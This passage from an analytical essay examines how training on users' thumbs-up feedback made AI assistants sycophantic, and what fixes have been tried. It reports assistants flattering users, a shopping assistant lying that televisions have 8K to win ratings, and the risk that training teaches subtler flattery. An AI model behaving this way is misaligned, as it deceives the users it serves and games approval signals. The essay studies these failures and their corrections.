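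The risk may depend on how ties are broken and which tweets are available. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the algorithm had picked half of it, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents.

The participants in the study by Milli and colleagues were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured their reactions to single tweets. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months, Guess and colleagues found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups. The feelings that Milli and colleagues recorded may therefore have passed quickly. But neither study could measure what happens if people learn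 to write angrier posts because those posts spread further. Training an assistant directly changes what the model writes, so that step doesn't require human writers to change their habits.

### What the history can't show

No country has had a mature commercial broadcasting system without ratings, so there is nothing to compare the American record with. NBC sold airtime for a few years before regular ratings began in 1930, but radio was then too new to show what would have happened later without them. The BBC is not a suitable comparison either, because it was funded differently and it also measured its audience.

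Even without ratings, advertisers would have wanted large audiences and looked for other signs of them, such as the listeners' letters that NBC received in 1929. Some of the faults people blame on ratings may therefore come from selling audiences to advertisers, and would have existed however accurate the count was. Those faults may not carry over to OpenAI, which gets most of its income from sources other than advertising.

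Other things changed at the same time as the programmes. Cable had spread by the time the ten Pennsylvania stations were running more sensational news, and CBS faced new demands from advertisers and a new federal rule when it cancelled its rural comedies. Ratings had existed for decades before both programming changes, so they can't by themselves explain why the programmes changed when they did.

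The historical record also overrepresents scandals. Quiz show producers testified to Congress and Rex Sparger ended up in court, while a producer who ignored the ratings and made an ordinary programme left little for historians to find. The scandals are evidence that some people were willing to cheat for a higher rating, but we can't use them to estimate how common cheating was.

The clearest evidence of how ratings affected broadcasting comes from cases in which a rating service changed its method and stations responded. Radio stations moved their advertising breaks to suit the quarter-hour rule and adjusted their music after the portable meter arrived, and the measurement was probably the cause. But most of these changes were small, and they provide little evidence of how decades of ratings affected public taste.

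Developers can compare assistants trained with and without user approval, a kind of comparison that broadcasting never had. Meta did this when it tested versions of its assistant trained with and without users' heart reactions.

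## Which corrections have been tried on assistants, and did they work?

OpenAI reported a sharp fall in sycophancy in GPT-5 after measuring the behaviour and training against it. Researchers have made a shopping assistant more honest by training it on the opinions simulated buyers gave after learning what they had actually bought. But other researchers who put the same questions to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 found that sycophancy had grown. Companies have promised outside audits and officials have demanded them, but none of the plans clearly covers how developers use thumbs-up data.

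### Letting testers stop a launch

OpenAI withdrew HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that some of its own testers had doubted. On 2 May 2025, it promised that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could stop future launches, based on testers' impressions or rough measurements alone, even if the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. It also promised to let volunteers try some versions before release and to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

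Outsiders can't easily check whether testers now have more influence. The public never sees a version that testers block, and may never hear about their doubts if OpenAI launches it anyway. OpenAI could help outsiders check by publishing how many versions its testers objected to and how many of those it launched.

OpenAI now blocks models over some kinds of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes new alignment tests that could stop OpenAI's own staff from using a model widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them after a security incident, and the results it highlights are about whether the model respects security limits and stays within its instructions. The tests are evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model it considers dangerous, but not that it would delay one for being too flattering.

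### Training against a sycophancy score

OpenAI's first response to HH was to change the system prompt. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, staff took conversations that resembled real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. A flattering answer could then receive a lower reward even if users would have liked it.

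OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 with the latest version of GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that might draw out flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, or 64 per cent less, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI also examined a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

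The random sample is the better evidence because it avoids the main weakness of thumbs-up data, which is that users choose which answers OpenAI looks at. But the percentages don't show how common sycophancy had been. A fall of 69 per cent could mean a drop from 10 per cent of answers to about 3 per cent, or from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, then evaluated it using sycophancy scores. If the same scoring method produced both, much as thumbs-up clicks had for HH, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that method could detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, warns that such training could eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. It also accepts that GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that "forcing it to be more subtle is indeed a large improvement".

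Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's account. Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists, who did not use OpenAI's score, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. This skill is related, but a model could recognise distress and still praise a bad business plan.

### Asking people once they know the result

In its first statement about HH, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The idea is that people may judge advice better after they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this idea on an assistant that helps people shop. (RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

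Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of those on sale has it. Score a suitable purchase at the lowest price as 1, an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims that one set has 8K, and the shopper is 90 per cent sure this is true, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

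A shopper who rates the assistant at this point will probably rate it highly, even though the purchase is really worth −1. Collecting feedback after the television arrives, instead of during the conversation, therefore rewards the assistant for telling the truth rather than for lying.

Liang and colleagues had a language model play the shopper, because waiting for deliveries would make training slow and deliberately letting people make bad purchases would be wrong. The model talked to two versions of the assistant, decided what to buy each time, and learned whether the product met its requirements before choosing the version it preferred. The assistant can't change what the simulation reveals after the purchase, even if it has persuaded the shopper that a television has 8K.

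The simulation can be somewhat wrong and still discourage the lie. If it wrongly gave the television a 30 per cent chance of having 8K, buying it would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is still worse than buying nothing. If the simulated chance were above 50 per cent, training would reward the lie again.

Liang and colleagues trained small open models on 10,000 comparisons, made either before or after the simulated shopper learned the result. With the earlier comparisons, the shoppers' satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of their decisions fell below zero. In one example, an assistant trained on the earlier comparisons said that two televisions had 8K when neither did, while one trained on the later comparisons correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

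The researchers then recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of the two assistants. Participants rated the service after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
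| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people liked the two assistants about equally. An A/B test that counted thumbs-ups at that point would have found almost no difference between an assistant that usually left people with regrets and one that usually didn't.

The first ratings were also a better guide to quality when the assistant was honest. People who gave higher ratings to the assistant trained on hindsight had generally made better decisions, but there was no significant relationship for the other assistant. Immediate approval may therefore be least reliable when an assistant is dishonest, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

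Honesty barely lowered users' immediate approval of the shopping assistant, whereas Naveed and Fain's participants found their accuracy-first model less respectful and less satisfying. This may be because people mind hearing that they are wrong about politics more than hearing that a television lacks a feature.

#### Where hindsight doesn't help

Training on hindsight made the assistant more honest about products but barely changed its general sycophancy. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

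Shopping also suits this method unusually well because a buyer can check whether a television has 8K, whereas someone who follows bad advice about a quarrel may never find out what an apology would have achieved. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages and complex causes would need more elaborate simulations.

Even in the shopping trial, people who bought nothing received no further information. Training on their ratings might therefore not penalize an assistant for talking people out of good purchases. This risk is realistic, because in Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model that could no longer lie about bookings learned to discourage people from making them.

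Long-term satisfaction has the same weakness when nothing corrects a user's false belief. If ChatGPT has convinced a user that a worthless mathematical theory is right, the user could be just as pleased a month later.

#### Expert judgement

Experts can sometimes recognise a harmful answer that the user would have liked. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October 2025, on which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. The experts helped the model recognise distress more reliably, respond with care and direct people to real-world support. OpenAI reported that answers falling short of its desired behaviour became 65 to 80 per cent less common.

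This is a large improvement, but OpenAI both defined good behaviour and reported the results. Experts are also expensive and can read only a tiny fraction of the conversations that hundreds of millions of people have each day. Beville's complaint about critics imposing their own taste is weak when a clinician is judging an answer to someone who is suicidal, but it would be stronger if experts decided how cheerful an assistant should be.

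### Written rules

The 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic asked Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage people to use or rely on it more than is good for them.

A written rule did not prevent the failure in April 2025, even though OpenAI considered, among other things, whether answers followed the Model Spec when it designed its rewards. OpenAI later wrote that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests to back them.

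A developer can turn a rule into a score and train a model on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. This gives the developer a better chance of making the rule work than regulators had when stations counted *The Flintstones* as educational. The developer still has to make sure the score measures what the rule was meant to achieve.

OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and its policy is that a model should not encourage dependence in users of any age. In difficult test conversations written for users under 18, OpenAI found that Astra followed the rules on emotional reliance better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warns that these hard cases don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. The results are also weak evidence about adults, who include most of the people known to have protested at losing GPT-4o.

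### Did sycophancy fall between 2025 and late 2026?

The GPT-5 results compare models that were in use at the same time, so they don't show what happened in the following year. Comparing GPT-5's 0.052 with a score from a 2026 system card would be a mistake. OpenAI warns that its policies, tests and scoring methods change, so results from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones.

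A fairer method is to give old and new models the same test. Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited quirks of language models, described between late 2022 and late 2025, and put the prompts from the original papers to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared from the newer models, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. For instance, new models almost always count the letters in "strawberry" correctly. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with users, according to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report from the Russian magazine TechInsider.

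This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results. GPT-5 could have improved while other companies' models got worse, or OpenAI's later models could have lost some of the improvement. The two tests may also measure different behaviour, since OpenAI's used messages resembling its users' conversations and Stanford's used prompts from academic papers. But the Stanford comparison is broader, and it doesn't support the idea that the industry solved the problem after April 2025.

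Sycophancy grew while many other faults disappeared, possibly because users dislike an assistant that can't count letters but many like one that agrees with them. Developers would then have had a stronger commercial reason to fix the counting than the sycophancy. The Stanford comparison can't test this explanation because it covers only how the models behaved, not why.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M also found that a chatbot might at first reject an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, but repeat it after a user pushed back enough times. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that, according to the university, AI companies have made substantial changes since the study. So the results may describe older models better than current ones.

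Dropping thumbs-up data would not be enough to reverse the trend, because Yang and colleagues found that the training stage in which models imitate example answers generally added more flattery to personal advice than any other stage.

### The cost of a less agreeable assistant

A company that reduces sycophancy risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't, as the protests from users who found GPT-5 cold suggest. An assistant that has learned to avoid agreement may also quibble with users who are right.

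As a partial answer, OpenAI promised after withdrawing HH to offer several default personalities and easier ways for users to adjust how ChatGPT behaves. This could help if people mostly missed GPT-4o's manner. There is some reason to think it might, because Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no significant difference to how people judged their disputes.

However, *SPINE* (2026), a test of sycophancy under sustained pressure, cites earlier work in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Both findings could be true. Warm words may do no harm in themselves, but the training that produces them may also make a model more willing to agree. A developer that offers a friendlier personality should therefore test that version for sycophancy separately.

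Personal settings can also undo a correction. If a user asks for encouragement, the model may encourage everything. Similarly, user profiles increased inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests.

### Outside tests and audits

University researchers can test a company's models without its permission, but they see only the models' answers. They can tell that a model flatters people, but not whether training on thumbs-up data caused this. The Media Rating Council's auditors, by contrast, could examine a rating service's records.

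#### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about the harm that sycophantic and delusional answers could do. They said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make a model more sycophantic if developers give it too much influence (Attorneys General, 2025). They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026.

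Several of the changes the attorneys general wanted would make it easier for outsiders to check a model. They wanted independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. Companies would have to publish their own safety results before launch and keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue.

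None of the 16 demands specifically requires an audit of user feedback, but two come fairly close. One would require companies to report publicly on their datasets, which might include records of clicks. The other would require them to publish the changes they made to training when they found sycophantic answers. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the thumbs-up signal after withdrawing HH, but such a rule would make a less forthcoming company describe a similar correction.

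The attorneys general also asked companies to train everyone who provides feedback for reinforcement learning in the company's policy on sycophancy. This is sensible for paid raters, whom a company can instruct to check facts before they reward agreement. But a company can't train hundreds of millions of users before they click a thumbs-up, and those users are judging answers to their own questions.

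The letter warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law, but it was not a court order. By October 2026 several states had sued OpenAI. The threat of lawsuits could push AI companies to improve, as the threat of regulation pushed rating services. It could also make them more reluctant to publish evidence of sycophancy that a state might use against them.

#### The auditors due by the end of 2026

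In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. By 31 January 2027, each company is also due to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

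User feedback is probably outside the scope of this work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies' controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would not cover an assistant that tells someone to skip their medicine. The auditors' broader task is to monitor "model safety", which a company could interpret to include sycophancy, but the published commitments don't require it to.

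Under the agreement, each company hires its own auditor, whereas the Media Rating Council hires the accountants who audit a rating service. So a company could replace an auditor who asked awkward questions about its training.

An auditor who only tested finished models could probably catch flattery as blatant as HH's. To find out whether user feedback had caused it, the auditor would need the company's training records, including the weight on each reward.
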